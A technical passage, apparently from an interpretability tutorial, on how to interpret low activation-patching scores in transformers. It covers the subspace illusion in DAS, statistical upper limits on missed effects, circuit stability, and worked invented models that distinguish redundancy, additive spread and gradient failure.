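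Arora and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on subject–verb agreement in four kinds of sentence. They ranked the units on 300 prompt pairs, then kept the highest-scoring ones and, on 40 new pairs, replaced the others with their means. Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of an MLP layer's output, each of which mixes many neurons. Scoring the neurons themselves, after the activation function, gave circuits about 100 times smaller. The remaining gap between neurons and autoencoder features closed when they replaced integrated gradients with RelP, which treats the network's nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers. About 200 neurons then came close to reproducing the full model's behaviour.

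Low scores for MLP output coordinates are weak evidence that an effect is spread out. Arora and colleagues suggest that neurons do better than these coordinates because the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages information to align with individual neurons. Scoring neurons takes no extra training, so it makes sense to try it before training an autoencoder.

A harder task than agreement gave a longer list of neurons. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, 257 neurons passed a threshold of 0.5% of the summed top logits. Arora and colleagues selected 23 of these by hand and sorted them into six groups. For five of the groups, scaling the group's activations changed the model's top answer. For most of 50 such questions, scaling one neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state. A few neurons can thus have large effects even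 when many others contribute a little.

Edges give more detail, but the effect may still be spread across many of them. In the agreement task, it took about 100,000 edges among the top 1,000 neurons to exceed 80% faithfulness.

Concentration also depends on how the model was trained. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models trained with most weights forced to zero. Their circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with similar pretraining loss. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be interpreted individually, far more than in ordinary models.

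These results show that a task can be done without a diffuse mechanism, but not which mechanism a different model uses. In the 2025 work, studying an existing model involves training a sparse model together with linear maps between the two models' activations. Any conclusion about the existing model depends on those maps.

### The subspace illusion

A learned direction can have a large effect although the model doesn't normally use it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. Their smallest example is a network with one input x, three hidden units and one output:

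hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃ = x

The first unit varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant because it is always zero. Only the third passes the input on to the output.

Now suppose x is 1, and the researcher patches from a run with x = 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 · 2 + 1 = 5. Patching the third unit gives the same output, but here the third unit hasn't changed. The first unit differs between the two runs, and patching along this direction carries part of that difference into the second unit, activating it.

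Patching along the perpendicular direction (1, −1, 0)/√2 instead lowers the output by 4, from 1 to −3. The two effects cancel when both units are patched together, so the output does not change.

The same thing can happen in an MLP layer. Let W be the matrix that turns the neurons' activations into the layer's output. A learned direction v can be written as n + r, where W ignores n (Wn = 0) and r is the part it reads. Patching along v changes the layer's output by

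(δ · n + δ · r) Wr

The first term lets a difference that the layer normally ignores reach the output through r. In GPT-2 small, W maps 3,072 neurons to 768 dimensions, so it ignores at least 2,304 dimensions.

Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in the layer-8 MLP on the IOI task. This layer lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, but earlier work had found no significant contribution from it. They used DAS to find a direction that encodes the order of the two names, and compared it with a direction found in the residual stream after the same layer. The table shows the fall in the logit difference as a percentage of its original value. A fall of more than 100% means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

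| Patched at the last token | Layer-8 MLP neurons | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that is read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the part that is ignored | 0% | 13.9% |

For the residual stream, "read" means read by the three name movers' queries. When the part that is not read is removed, the residual-stream direction keeps most of its effect, while the MLP direction loses about 70%. The residual-stream direction is also similar to the direction that the name movers' attention is most sensitive to, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

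The MLP may still contain two real signals that cancel. Makelov and colleagues consider this less likely, partly because DAS found an even stronger direction after they replaced the MLP's weights with random ones. They expect illusory directions in most MLP layers between two components that communicate through the residual stream. They also found such directions for factual recall, which may explain why Hase and colleagues found that edits can work in layers where tracing finds little.

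### The reply and later tests

Wu, Geiger and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and regard these directions as facts about distributed representations. In the three-unit example, they remove the ignored part of the correct direction (0, 0, 1) and find that the remainder has only 20% of the original effect, so the test would reject the true mechanism.

This objection is sound for the toy network, but the 20% depends on leaving the remaining part at its reduced length. If that part is rescaled to length 1, as subspace patching requires, both the correct direction and the illusory one recover the full effect. With or without rescaling, the test can't distinguish the two directions in a network with a single output. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial there, since rotating the hidden units swaps the directions' roles. Their argument about GPT-2 depends on treating the MLP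 layer as a meaningful unit and on the other checks.

Wu and colleagues also point out that the MLP direction changed the answer on only 4.2% of pairs, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues respond that three components with effects of this size could together change the answer. For a study of low scores, the logit difference is again the better measure. Wu and colleagues make a stronger criticism of the factual-recall experiment, which is that each direction was trained and tested on a single pair of facts and so may not generalise.

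The positions later moved closer. Atticus Geiger, an author of both DAS and the reply, also co-authored the conference version of the original paper. In that version, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) say that the effect appears strongest when the search overfits a small dataset.

The training objective can inflate effects too. At the last state before the output, where patching the whole state gives exactly the total effect, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS with cross-entropy and found a direction in Qwen2.5-0.5B with three times that effect. Cross-entropy keeps rewarding a larger change. Training DAS to match the total effect instead removed most of the excess across fourteen models. DAS trained with cross-entropy also found effects at sites inside the network where patching the whole state had no significant effect. A researcher who turns to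 DAS after a scan gives low scores could therefore get high scores at sites that have little effect.

Researchers have not settled how often this involves dormant pathways. In four language models, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted pathways that stayed inactive on all normal test prompts. On a pronoun task, when the pathways pushed individual neurons outside their usual range, the pathways supplied more than half of the decision margin in 81% to 100% of DAS's successes. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches relied on such unusual activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on an agreement task when Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the main directions at the last token.

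The low figures are only partly reassuring, because the check is unreliable for pathways in which every neuron stays within its normal range. Liu and Chen also patched the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues expect fewer illusions than in MLP layers.

### Checks on a learned direction

No single check is decisive, but these five cover different ways in which a direction can mislead.

1. **Patch the whole activation at the same site.** If the direction has a much larger effect than the whole, the rest of the activation is opposing it or the search has exploited an unused path.
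2. **Remove the part that later weights ignore.** Rescale what remains and patch again. A large loss is a warning sign, though the toy example shows that this test can fail.
3. **Test on new names and templates.** With 500 training pairs and 3,072 neurons, there is usually a direction that fits any labelling of the pairs, even a random one.
4. **Repeat the search with random weights in the layer.** If it succeeds just as well, the original result is poor evidence that the layer computes the variable.
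5. **Trace the direction through the network.** Earlier components should write to it and later ones should respond as they do in normal runs. Liu and Chen test this by holding later neurons within the ranges they show in normal runs with the same answer. The distance of the patched activation from normal ones is a poor substitute, because on the pronoun task it identified planted pathways less well than chance.

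### When a new unit is justified

The best reason to change the unit is that patching a whole component or group has a clear effect that doesn't appear when its parts are patched individually. A specific hypothesis about the missing variable strengthens the case. If patching the whole has almost no effect, as with the layer-8 MLP, a high-scoring direction inside it needs much stronger evidence.

Trying units until one scores highly makes a false positive more likely. To limit this, the researcher should choose which units to try, the metric and the threshold before seeing the scores, and start with units that need no training. The researcher can train units on one set of prompts, choose between them on a second, and measure the final result on a third. The report should list every unit tried, including those that scored low.

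The highest score is a poor basis for comparing types of unit, since one direction can combine thousands of neurons. It is fairer to compare how many units of each type it takes to reach the same faithfulness on the same prompts, with any reconstruction error counted separately. DAS directions also need to be compared with directions found by the same search in a control network, because the method's flexibility alone can produce a high score.

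## How large a missed effect could still be

Scores may stay low even after a researcher has used exact patching, widened the scan, tested groups of components and tried other units. Reporting that no component had a detectable effect is then accurate, but it is a weak claim because a scan with too few prompts would give the same result. It is more useful to show that any missed effect is smaller than a stated size.

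### No detected effect and a limited effect

The table compares a small scan and a large one for the earlier example of a head whose effect averages 0.05 logits, with a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompt pairs.

| Prompt pairs | Standard error | Distinguishable from zero | Upper limit (95% confidence) | Detection limit (80% power) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.1 | No | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| 2,500 | 0.01 | Yes | 0.066 | 0.028 |

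The large scan is the better evidence that the head contributes little, because it detects an effect and bounds it below 0.07 logits. The small scan detects no effect, but its data are compatible with one of 0.22 logits.

Researchers usually test the hypothesis that the effect is zero, but failing to reject it doesn't put an upper limit on the effect's size. To get an upper limit, they need to reject the hypothesis that the effect is at least θ, for some size θ.

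The detection limit in the last column is the size of true effect that the usual test would detect 80% of the time. It depends on the number of pairs and their spread but not on the measured effect, so it is useful for planning a scan. One scan in five would miss an effect of exactly that size, so the detection limit does not put an upper limit on the true effect.

### The subset-sampling test

Kramár and colleagues use the random-subset method, described earlier, to set an upper limit for all the components that attribution patching ranked low. The test works as follows:

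1. Patch the top-ranked components exactly and set them aside. In their examples, these were the top 1,024.
2. Patch random subsets of the remaining components, including each one with probability p, and record the joint effects.
3. For each component, subtract the average effect of the runs without it from the average effect of the runs with it. Call the difference D.
4. Compute the standard error of D as √(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀), where s₁ and n₁ are the standard deviation and number of the runs with the component, and s₀ and n₀ those of the runs without it.
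5. Choose a θ and take "the effect is at least θ in size" as the hypothesis to reject. The test statistic is (θ − |D|) divided by the standard error, and Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different spreads, turns it into a p-value.
6. Find the largest p-value among all the components. If it is below 0.01, reject the hypothesis for all of them at once.
7. Repeat with other values of θ and report the smallest one that the test still rejects. This is the upper limit at 99% confidence.

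The test needs no correction for the number of components, because a single component with a large p-value is enough to prevent the rejection.

Suppose a researcher tests the 36,864 neurons of GPT-2 small at the last position, with p = 0.01 and 10,000 runs whose effects have a standard deviation of 0.2 logits. Each neuron is in about 100 runs, so the standard error of D is about 0.02. A neuron with D = 0.03 has an upper limit of 0.03 + 2.36 × 0.02, or about 0.08. The limit for the whole set is higher because the neuron with the largest difference determines it. Even if no neuron has an effect, the largest of 36,864 differences will be about 4.2 standard errors by chance, which gives a limit of about 0.13.

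Halving this limit takes four times as many runs. For one prompt pair, that would be more than the 36,864 passes needed to patch every neuron exactly. For averages over many pairs, each run can use a different pair, and Kramár and colleagues say the test takes much less compute than patching their top 1,024 components on every pair.

The calculation assumes that the effects of the runs are roughly normally distributed and not skewed. Kramár and colleagues found this was usually true, but suggest that a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the runs, may be more reliable.

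The upper limit also applies only to the average signed effect, so a component with a low limit can still have large effects on individual prompts if those effects cancel out or occur on very few prompts. Kramár and colleagues noticed a few components that respond only to a particular name. One of their sets has 120 IOI pairs, and an effect of 4 logits on only one pair would average about 0.03 logits across the set. Computing a separate limit for each name or template would reveal such cases.

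### Why duplicates pass

The test assumes that the effect of patching a subset is roughly the sum of its members' single effects. Suppose that components A and B can each supply the same 4 logits. Patching either one alone changes nothing, but patching both lowers the metric by 4. If p is 0.01, only 1% of the subsets that contain A also contain B. The average effect is therefore only 0.01 × 4 = 0.04 logits larger in runs that patch A than in runs that don't. The same is true of B, so both estimates are well below the limit of 0.13 in the example. With three interchangeable components, each would appear to contribute only 0.01² × 4 = 0.0004 logits.

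In this case, the limit is correct for single effects, which are zero, but it doesn't apply to the pair. Interactions can also make the limit wrong for single effects. For example, if a component has a single effect of 0.2 and its interactions with all the other components add up to −20, its expected D is 0.2 − 0.01 × 20 = 0.

At p = 0.1, A and B would each appear to contribute 0.4 logits, but the estimates would be noisier. Kramár and colleagues used 0.01 or 0.03 because higher values performed worse in their searches. A second, smaller set of runs with a high p is a reasonable compromise.

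It also helps to look at the individual runs with the largest effects. At p = 0.01, an average of one subset in 10,000 contains both A and B. Such a run would have an effect of about 4 logits, 20 times the standard deviation of the others. Patching that subset again with some members left out would identify the pair. But there is a 37% chance that none of the 10,000 subsets contains both.

### Variation between samples and settings

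An upper limit on the size of a missed effect accounts for chance in the choice of prompts and subsets, but not for other settings or kinds of prompt, which can change the result considerably.

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* measured the exact effects of connections in GPT-2 small on individual prompts. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often close to half its mean. For estimates from edge attribution patching, it often exceeded the mean. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 100 prompts gives a standard error of a tenth of the mean. But a circuit search keeps or drops each connection based on its average, so even small errors can reverse decisions near the cut-off.

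To measure the consequences, the study reran EAP-IG on 100 datasets, each resampled with replacement from the original prompts. It compared the resulting circuits by their Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The index averaged 0.56 across three models and three tasks. At that value, two circuits of equal size share 72% of their connections. The average was 0.79 with newly generated prompts and 0.80 with paraphrased ones, though the paraphrase figure excludes the subject–verb agreement task.

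Settings had an even larger effect in some comparisons. On the task of completing a year with a later one, two versions of EAP-IG found circuits of 10 and 28 connections in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The circuits disagreed with the full model on 20% and 19% of prompts, respectively, but had only three connections in common (a Jaccard index of 0.086).

Many of the circuits in this study were tiny, and some worked badly. On the IOI task, the circuits for the same Llama model had 3 to 12 connections and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. Their instability is weak evidence about larger circuits that reproduce the model's behaviour well.

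The study recommends reporting the average Jaccard index over at least 100 resampled datasets, and tentatively suggests 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. The index can also show whether the ranking from a low-scoring scan contains any information. Two random selections of 26 heads from 144 have an average index of about 0.10. If the top 26 heads from two sets of prompts overlap no more than that, the ranking is probably noise, but if they overlap much more, some of the small effects are real. This comparison only works if the two sets share no prompts, because shared prompts make even random errors agree.

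### Circuits from different inputs

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether different circuits mean different mechanisms. In their copying task, a sequence of random words repeats its first five words at the end, and the model must give the word that followed them the first time. They divided the vocabulary into four frequency bands and added a mixed set as a control. For each of these five conditions and each of five Pythia models, they generated three datasets and searched for a circuit on each dataset with ACDC, a greedy method that removes one connection at a time, which produced 75 circuits in total.

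Pairs of circuits from the same word-frequency band had average Jaccard indices of 0.39 to 0.80, depending on the model, and pairs from different bands had 0.37 to 0.76. Changing the word frequency therefore altered the circuits little more than repeating the search did. Of the connections that appeared in only one band's circuits, 1% to 2% appeared in all three searches for that band.

They then added each band's own connections to the core that all five conditions shared. The resulting accuracy gain on the other bands was 81% to 97% as large as the gain on the band the connections came from. A connection's absence from one band's circuit is therefore poor evidence that it doesn't matter for that band, because many of the missing connections would have helped there too.

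The paper also gives a detection limit for its negative result. The comparison had 80% power only for advantages of at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points on a band's own prompts, depending on the model. The measured advantages were 1.6 to 2.9 points and statistically significant, so the case against specialised circuits rests instead on further tests with other replacement values. With zeros, the advantage fell to at most 1.2 points, and with means it was not significant in any model. The test with means is more convincing, because zeroing left the largest models near chance, where any difference would look small.

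Bayat Makou and colleagues also say that they did not test for specialisation by token position or by feature within a component. They could have missed either, because their circuits treat all token positions alike and consist of connections between whole components.

### Positive controls

A positive control can catch systematic mistakes that a confidence limit doesn't cover, such as a bug that patches the wrong position. The researcher runs the same code, with the same metric, patching direction and cut-off, on a case where the answer is known, such as the IOI task in GPT-2 small. If the name movers score low there too, low scores on a new task are weak evidence that an effect is small. On IOI, Zhang and Nanda's detection rule found only one of the three name movers with swapped names, which is the kind of weakness a positive control can expose.

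A method that detects a strong effect may still miss a weak one. Diluting the known effect is one way to test this. If nine tenths of the pairs consist of two identical prompts, every effect on those pairs is zero, and L9H9's average noising effect falls from 0.294 to 0.029 logits. Repeating the scan at several dilutions shows how small an effect the method can find.

In models compiled from a written program, every component of the true circuit is known, so the researcher can count the ones the method missed. If the method misses none of 60, the miss rate for components of that kind is below 5% with 95% confidence. However, most of the compiled models that Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested had almost no interactions, so this rate may not apply to trained models, and it is not evidence that the method can find duplicates.

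Small trained models can be used to check whether a method detects a known difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained transformers to copy a word from the prompt when given one cue, and to ignore the prompt and use a memorised pairing when given another. By removing components directly, they confirmed that six of the trained models used different groups of components for the two rules. Their circuit search and transfer tests detected the difference in these models. This control shows that the tests can detect a clear separation, but not how small a separation they would miss.

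A control for a claim about redundancy has to contain redundancy. The IOI circuit is suitable because it has eight documented backup heads, and a method that misses them can't support a claim that another task has none.

### Searching again after removing a circuit

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) is a good example of how to report a negative result. The paper studies how GPT-2 small and three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters predict whether the next noun is animate or inanimate. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for a person, such as "engineer", while "The bridge was flooded by the" calls for something inanimate, such as "storm". The metric is the average logit of more than 400 nouns for people minus the average logit of more than 400 inanimate nouns.

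In each model, they used EAP-IG to find a circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85. To look for a backup, they removed the circuit's connections, searched the rest of the network in the same way, and recorded the highest faithfulness across all circuit sizes. They also repeated the search after removing only the 20 highest-scoring connections. The last column comes from a separate test, in which they noised those 20 connections and left the rest of the model intact.

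| Model | Original circuit | Best new circuit, whole circuit removed | Best new circuit, top 20 removed | Full model, top 20 noised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.862 | 0.000433 | 0.024 | 0.014 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.921 | 0.000183 | 0.033 | 0.031 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.879 | 0.000066 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.856 | 0.000029 | 0.016 | 0.015 |

The second search found almost nothing in any model. Punzo and colleagues conclude only that no strong, compact backup appeared under the same search and metric. They add that finding one might require a different objective, different prompts or a much larger set of connections.

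Other controls by Punzo and colleagues make the result more credible. The most damaging of 100 other sets of 20 connections, drawn from ranks 21 to 200, still left a faithfulness of about 0.75 in each model. Searches with three random seeds and different prompts gave similar circuits, with Jaccard indices of 0.8 to 1.0. However, they kept only the 45% to 50% of prompt pairs on which each model showed the expected preference, so the result doesn't extend to the other pairs.

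The last two columns of the table are nearly equal, which suggests that the second search added little. With the top 20 connections noised, the rest of the model preserved only 1% to 6% of the effect, so there was little left for a search to find. The noising test alone is strong evidence against a backup that can take over without those 20 connections.

Neither test can find duplicates that depend on the removed connections. The connection from the embeddings to the first MLP layer has one of the highest scores in the animacy circuits. If several later components duplicate one another but all depend on that connection, removing it disables them all. Similarly, removing the S-inhibition heads along with the name movers in GPT-2 small would hide the backup name movers. Removing only the later part of a circuit before searching again would be a better test for such duplicates.

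The search method is another limitation. On the copying task, Bayat Makou and colleagues compared EAP-IG and ACDC at equal circuit sizes in models above 160 million parameters. EAP-IG's circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy, compared with 79% to 99% for ACDC's. They note that EAP-IG ranks connections independently, so the top-ranked ones may not form a connected circuit. A failed EAP-IG search is therefore more convincing if a second method also fails, or if a noising test supports the result, as in the animacy study.

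### What to report

A report of low scores should give

- the total effect with its standard error, the number of prompt pairs, and the share of pairs that filtering removed;
- the components, layers and token positions in the scan, and the parts of the network it left out;
- the metric, the patching direction, the replacement value, and whether the scores are exact or estimated;
- the largest exact single effect, and an upper limit for the components that were not patched individually, in logits and as a share of the total effect;
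- the confidence level of that limit and, for the subset-sampling test, the values of p and the number of runs;
- the joint effects of the groups tested, with random groups for comparison;
- how much the results changed with separate sets of prompts, other random seeds and at least one other replacement value;
- the result of a positive control, including the smallest effect it recovered;
- the forms of redundancy that the tests could not have detected.

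With the invented figures from the neuron example and a total effect of 4 logits, the central claim could read: "At the last position, no remaining neuron has an average noising effect above 0.13 logits, or 3% of the total effect (99% confidence, 10,000 random subsets, p = 0.01). This limit assumes approximately additive effects and does not rule out neurons that duplicate one another."

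## Telling the explanations apart: a worked comparison

The tests are easiest to compare on models whose mechanism is already known, so the five models below are invented. Each has 144 attention heads, none of which scores above 0.05 logits under attribution patching on the clean run.

### Five models with low scores

- No contrast: the logit difference is 4.0 on the clean prompt and 3.95 on the corrupted one. Five heads account for 0.01 logits each.
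- Additive spread: 100 heads each add 0.04 logits on the clean prompt and nothing on the corrupted one.
- Redundancy: two heads have outputs a and b, which are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The logit difference is 4 × max(a, b).
- Other location: the prompts differ in their last token, and the MLP layers turn its embedding into the answer without using any head.
- Gradient failure: one head's output x is 8 on the clean prompt and −8 on the corrupted one. The logit difference is 4 × sigmoid(x).

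In the redundancy and gradient failure models, an MLP layer computes the answer from the heads' outputs. A later head that did this would score about 4 logits. The MLP layer computes the maximum as 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b), the form that Chen and colleagues use for an OR gate. This function is flat when both heads are active, so the gradient is zero. A literal maximum has no unique slope where a equals b, and software that splits the slope evenly would give each head a score of 2.0.

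The table lists each test's result in logits. Effects are measured by noising unless the column is labeled otherwise, and "highest" means the highest-scoring single head.

| Model | Total effect | Highest gradient estimate | Highest exact effect | Sum of exact single effects | All heads together | Highest denoising effect | All MLP layers together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contrast | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0 |
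| Additive spread | 4.0 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Redundancy | 4.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Other location | 4.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Gradient failure | 4.0 | 0.02 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

No single column separates all five models. The total effect identifies only the first model, and only when measured in logits. As shares of the total effect, the five active heads in the first model score 20% each, which looks like a clear result, while the 100 heads in the additive model score 1% each.

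Exact patching identifies the gradient failure. As in the earlier saturation example, neither a gradient from the corrupted run nor a single second-order correction would bring the estimate close to 4.0. Zhang and Wang's proposed reliability score does flag the head, at 8 against a threshold of 0.3. In less extreme cases, applying the correction only to flagged components reduced the median error by 10% to 30% in three models.

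Patching all heads together identifies the other location only because the last token differs between the prompts. If the last token is the same, noising every head always gives the total effect, so the researcher can skip this test. The MLP layers may still do much of the computation, as they do in the redundancy and gradient failure models, so a large joint effect for them doesn't show that the heads are irrelevant.

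That leaves additive spread and redundancy. The joint effect of the heads is 4.0 in both models, but the single effects add up to 4.0 under additive spread and to 0 under redundancy. The sum has to keep the signs, because random errors don't cancel when absolute values are added. If the 144 scores in the redundancy model had random errors with a standard deviation of 0.015 logits, their absolute values would add up to about 1.7, or 43% of the total effect.

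Zhang and colleagues point out that low error in single effects doesn't imply a faithful circuit. In the redundancy model, for example, a circuit built from the heads with nonzero noising scores would be empty.

Denoising gives each redundant head the full 4.0, so their effects add up to twice the total effect. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) describes the same mismatch for components removed by editing the model's weights.

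### How real models compare

Perfect duplicates are an extreme case. Heimersheim and Nanda note that backup components usually compensate for only part of a loss, citing about 70% from the study of the Hydra effect. At that rate, a head that supplies 4 logits would still have a noising effect of 1.2. Compensation would have to exceed 98.75% to bring the effect below 0.05.

A uniformly low scan is easier to explain if the effect is also spread across many heads. With 70% compensation, 24 heads that each supply 0.167 logits would supply 4 logits in total, but each would score only 0.05. Compensation and the spread across heads would each explain part of the low scores.

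*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) tests for redundancy among induction heads in six models by removing three sets: the five heads that behave most like induction heads, the rest of a larger group identified from the weights alone, and the whole group. It treats non-additive effects as the sign of redundancy. It also notes that random controls are a problem in layers where most heads belong to the group, because a control set with the same number of heads per layer has to include some of the group's members.

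Counting changed answers can make an effect spread additively across components look like redundancy. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studies how models that process images and text behave when an image conflicts with what they have learned. In Qwen-VL 7B, it removed 21 heads that favour the learned answer. In 85.5% of the examples where removing all 21 changed the answer, removing any one of them alone did not.

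The paper calls this redundancy, but removing individual heads still lowered the learned answer's margin by 0.2 to 1.7 logits. The result could also arise if many heads each contributed part of the effect, without any duplication. Comparing the sum of these individual changes with the change from removing the heads together would help distinguish the two explanations. In PaliGemma 3B, the share was only 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

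### A model that looks additive

Comparing the sum of the individual scores with the joint effect misses interactions when positive and negative ones cancel. Suppose the 144 heads form 36 OR pairs and 36 AND pairs, and each pair adds 0.05 logits to the clean answer. Noising one head at a time gives each of the 72 heads in AND pairs a score of 0.05 and each head in OR pairs a score of zero, so the scores sum to 3.6. Noising all 144 heads together also has an effect of 3.6, because it removes 0.05 for each of the 72 pairs.

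Random subsets don't reveal the pairs on average either. If each head is in the subset with probability p, the expected effects are

OR pair: 0.05 × p²

AND pair: 0.05 × (2p − p²)

One pair of each kind gives 0.1p, so the whole model gives 3.6p. The average effect rises linearly with the size of the subset, as it would if the heads were independent.

The next table compares this model with one in which 72 heads contribute 0.05 logits each and the other 72 do nothing.

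| Test | Additive heads | OR and AND pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Noising scores | 72 heads at 0.05, 72 at 0 | 72 heads at 0.05, 72 at 0 |
| Average effect of a random half of the heads | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Denoising scores | 72 heads at 0.05, 72 at 0 | 72 heads at 0.05, 72 at 0 |
| Heads that score in both directions | 72 | 0 |
| Joint noising effect of the heads with a noising score of 0 | 0 | 1.8 |

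The two models have the same distribution of scores under noising and the same distribution under denoising. You can detect the pairs only by comparing the scores head by head, because in the paired model denoising gives 0.05 to exactly the heads that noising misses. The correlation between noising and denoising scores is −1 in the paired model and +1 in the additive one.

This comparison works even with imprecise scores. If random measurement errors have a standard deviation of 0.025 logits, as large as the spread of the true scores, the expected correlations are still about −0.5 and +0.5. Chance correlations are typically around 0.08 with 144 unrelated scores. The two scans should use separate prompts so that their errors are independent.

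The check in the last row of the table needs only noising. The researcher takes all the heads that scored near zero and patches them together, again on new prompts. In the paired model, these heads have a joint effect of 1.8, although their single effects add up to 0. For the other heads, the single effects add up to 3.6, but the joint effect is 1.8.

A researcher can also detect the pairs with the random-subset method by looking at the estimates for individual heads. The expected estimate is 0.05 × (1 − p) for a head in an AND pair and 0.05 × p for a head in an OR pair. At p = 0.5, all 144 heads have an expected estimate of 0.025, while the additive model still has 72 heads at 0.05 and 72 at 0.

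Zeroing a head can't substitute for noising it in the comparison with denoising. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* proves that the effect of patching a component depends on how much its signal differs between the prompts, while the effect of removing it depends on the size of the signal on one prompt. For example, a head's signal may be 10.0 on the clean prompt and 9.9 on the corrupted one, with each unit of signal adding 0.4 logits. Denoising the head then changes the metric by 0.04 and zeroing it changes the metric by 4.0, even though the head doesn't interact with anything.

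The exact balance between OR and AND pairs is contrived, but partial cancellation is realistic. In GPT-2 small, Chen and colleagues found that AND and OR gates contributed similar amounts to the output, and that ADDER gates contributed considerably more. A real model with this mixture would probably show a weaker correlation between the two scans than a perfectly negative one.

### From a suspicious head to its partner

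A difference between a head's noising and denoising effects shows that the head interacts with the rest of the model, but not which part it interacts with. The IOI heads show why a follow-up test is necessary. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that the two effects of the backup head L10H2 differ by only 0.07 logits, which could easily be mistaken for no interaction. Yet its noising effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31 once the name movers have been noised. Another backup, L11H2, harms the task by 0.36 logits in the intact model but helps it by 0.24 after the name movers are noised. Its score in the intact model is easy to notice but has the wrong sign for a backup.

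The most direct follow-up is to noise one head and measure the other's effect, which would grow if the other head is a backup and shrink if the two form a chain. Testing all pairs among the 72 heads that score only under denoising takes 2,556 runs per prompt pair, about a quarter of the number for all 144 heads. Attention patterns can narrow the search further.

Chen and colleagues used a similar test to check their labels for connections in GPT-2 small. They removed one or two connections into the same component, and repeated this 30 times for each component. For AND gates, removing two connections had about the same effect as removing one. For OR gates, removing one had little effect. For ADDER gates, removing two had a much larger effect than removing one.

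### A mixed case

Several explanations can apply to the same model. In the last invented model, the prompts differ in their last token, and the total effect of 4.0 logits has three parts:

- 40 heads write 0.03 logits each directly to the output, or 1.2 in total;
- two redundant heads feed an MLP layer that adds 1.6 if either is active;
- the MLP layers add another 1.2 from the last token's embedding, without using any head.

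No head has a noising effect above 0.03. The other tests return the following values.

| Test | Effect in logits |
|---|---|
| Sum of the heads' single noising effects | 1.2 |
| All heads together | 2.8 |
| All MLP layers together | 2.8 |
| All heads and MLP layers together | 4.0 |
| Highest denoising effect | 1.6, for two heads |
| Those two heads noised together | 1.6 |

Noising all heads leaves 1.2 logits of the total effect, so those 1.2 logits don't depend on the heads. The heads' joint effect exceeds the sum of their single effects by 1.6 logits, which points to an interaction. The denoising scan finds two candidate heads, and noising both accounts for the whole excess. The remaining 1.2 logits of the joint effect come from the 40 small contributions.

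The effect for all heads and the effect for all MLP layers add up to 5.6, more than the total effect of 4.0. The sum counts 1.6 twice because the redundant heads act through an MLP layer, so both figures include that part of the effect.

A researcher who stopped at the first positive result would explain at most 40% of the effect. The subtractions work this cleanly only because the effects of the three parts are additive. If the last-token path could also replace the redundant pair, for instance, noising all the heads would lower the metric by only 1.2, and the pair's effect would appear only when the researcher also disabled that path.

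### Choosing the next test

The table gives a sequence of comparisons to make when a scan of attention heads produces no high scores. "Low" means small compared with the total effect in logits, and each comparison needs a standard error.

| Test | Result | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Total effect | Near zero | Change the prompts or the metric, then scan again. |
| | Clearly above zero | Run control prompts without surface cues, then go to 2. |
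| 2. Residual stream after one layer, patched at all positions | Differs from the total effect | Look for a bug in the patching code. |
| | Equals the total effect | Go to 3. |
| 3. Exact noising of every head | Some heads score high | Noise them together. If they leave much of the total effect unexplained, go to 4. |
| | All heads score low | Go to 4. |
| 4. All heads noised together | Well below the total effect | Patch the MLP layers and the embeddings of the changed words. If the heads still have a clear joint effect, also go to 5. |
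| | Close to the total effect | Go to 5. |
| 5. Exact denoising of every head, compared with noising head by head | Similar scores, which add up to the heads' joint effect | Test groups of increasing size on new prompts, then test whether one shared direction carries the effect. |
| | Some heads score high only under denoising | Noise those heads together, then one at a time with the others already noised. |
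| | Low scores in both directions, but on different heads | Noise the heads that scored near zero in the noising scan together, then test pairs. |
| | Low scores in both directions, which add up to much less than the joint effect | Noise groups of heads with similar attention patterns. |
| 6. Sum of the separate parts identified so far | Well below the total effect | Noise the parts already found and repeat from 3 on the rest. |
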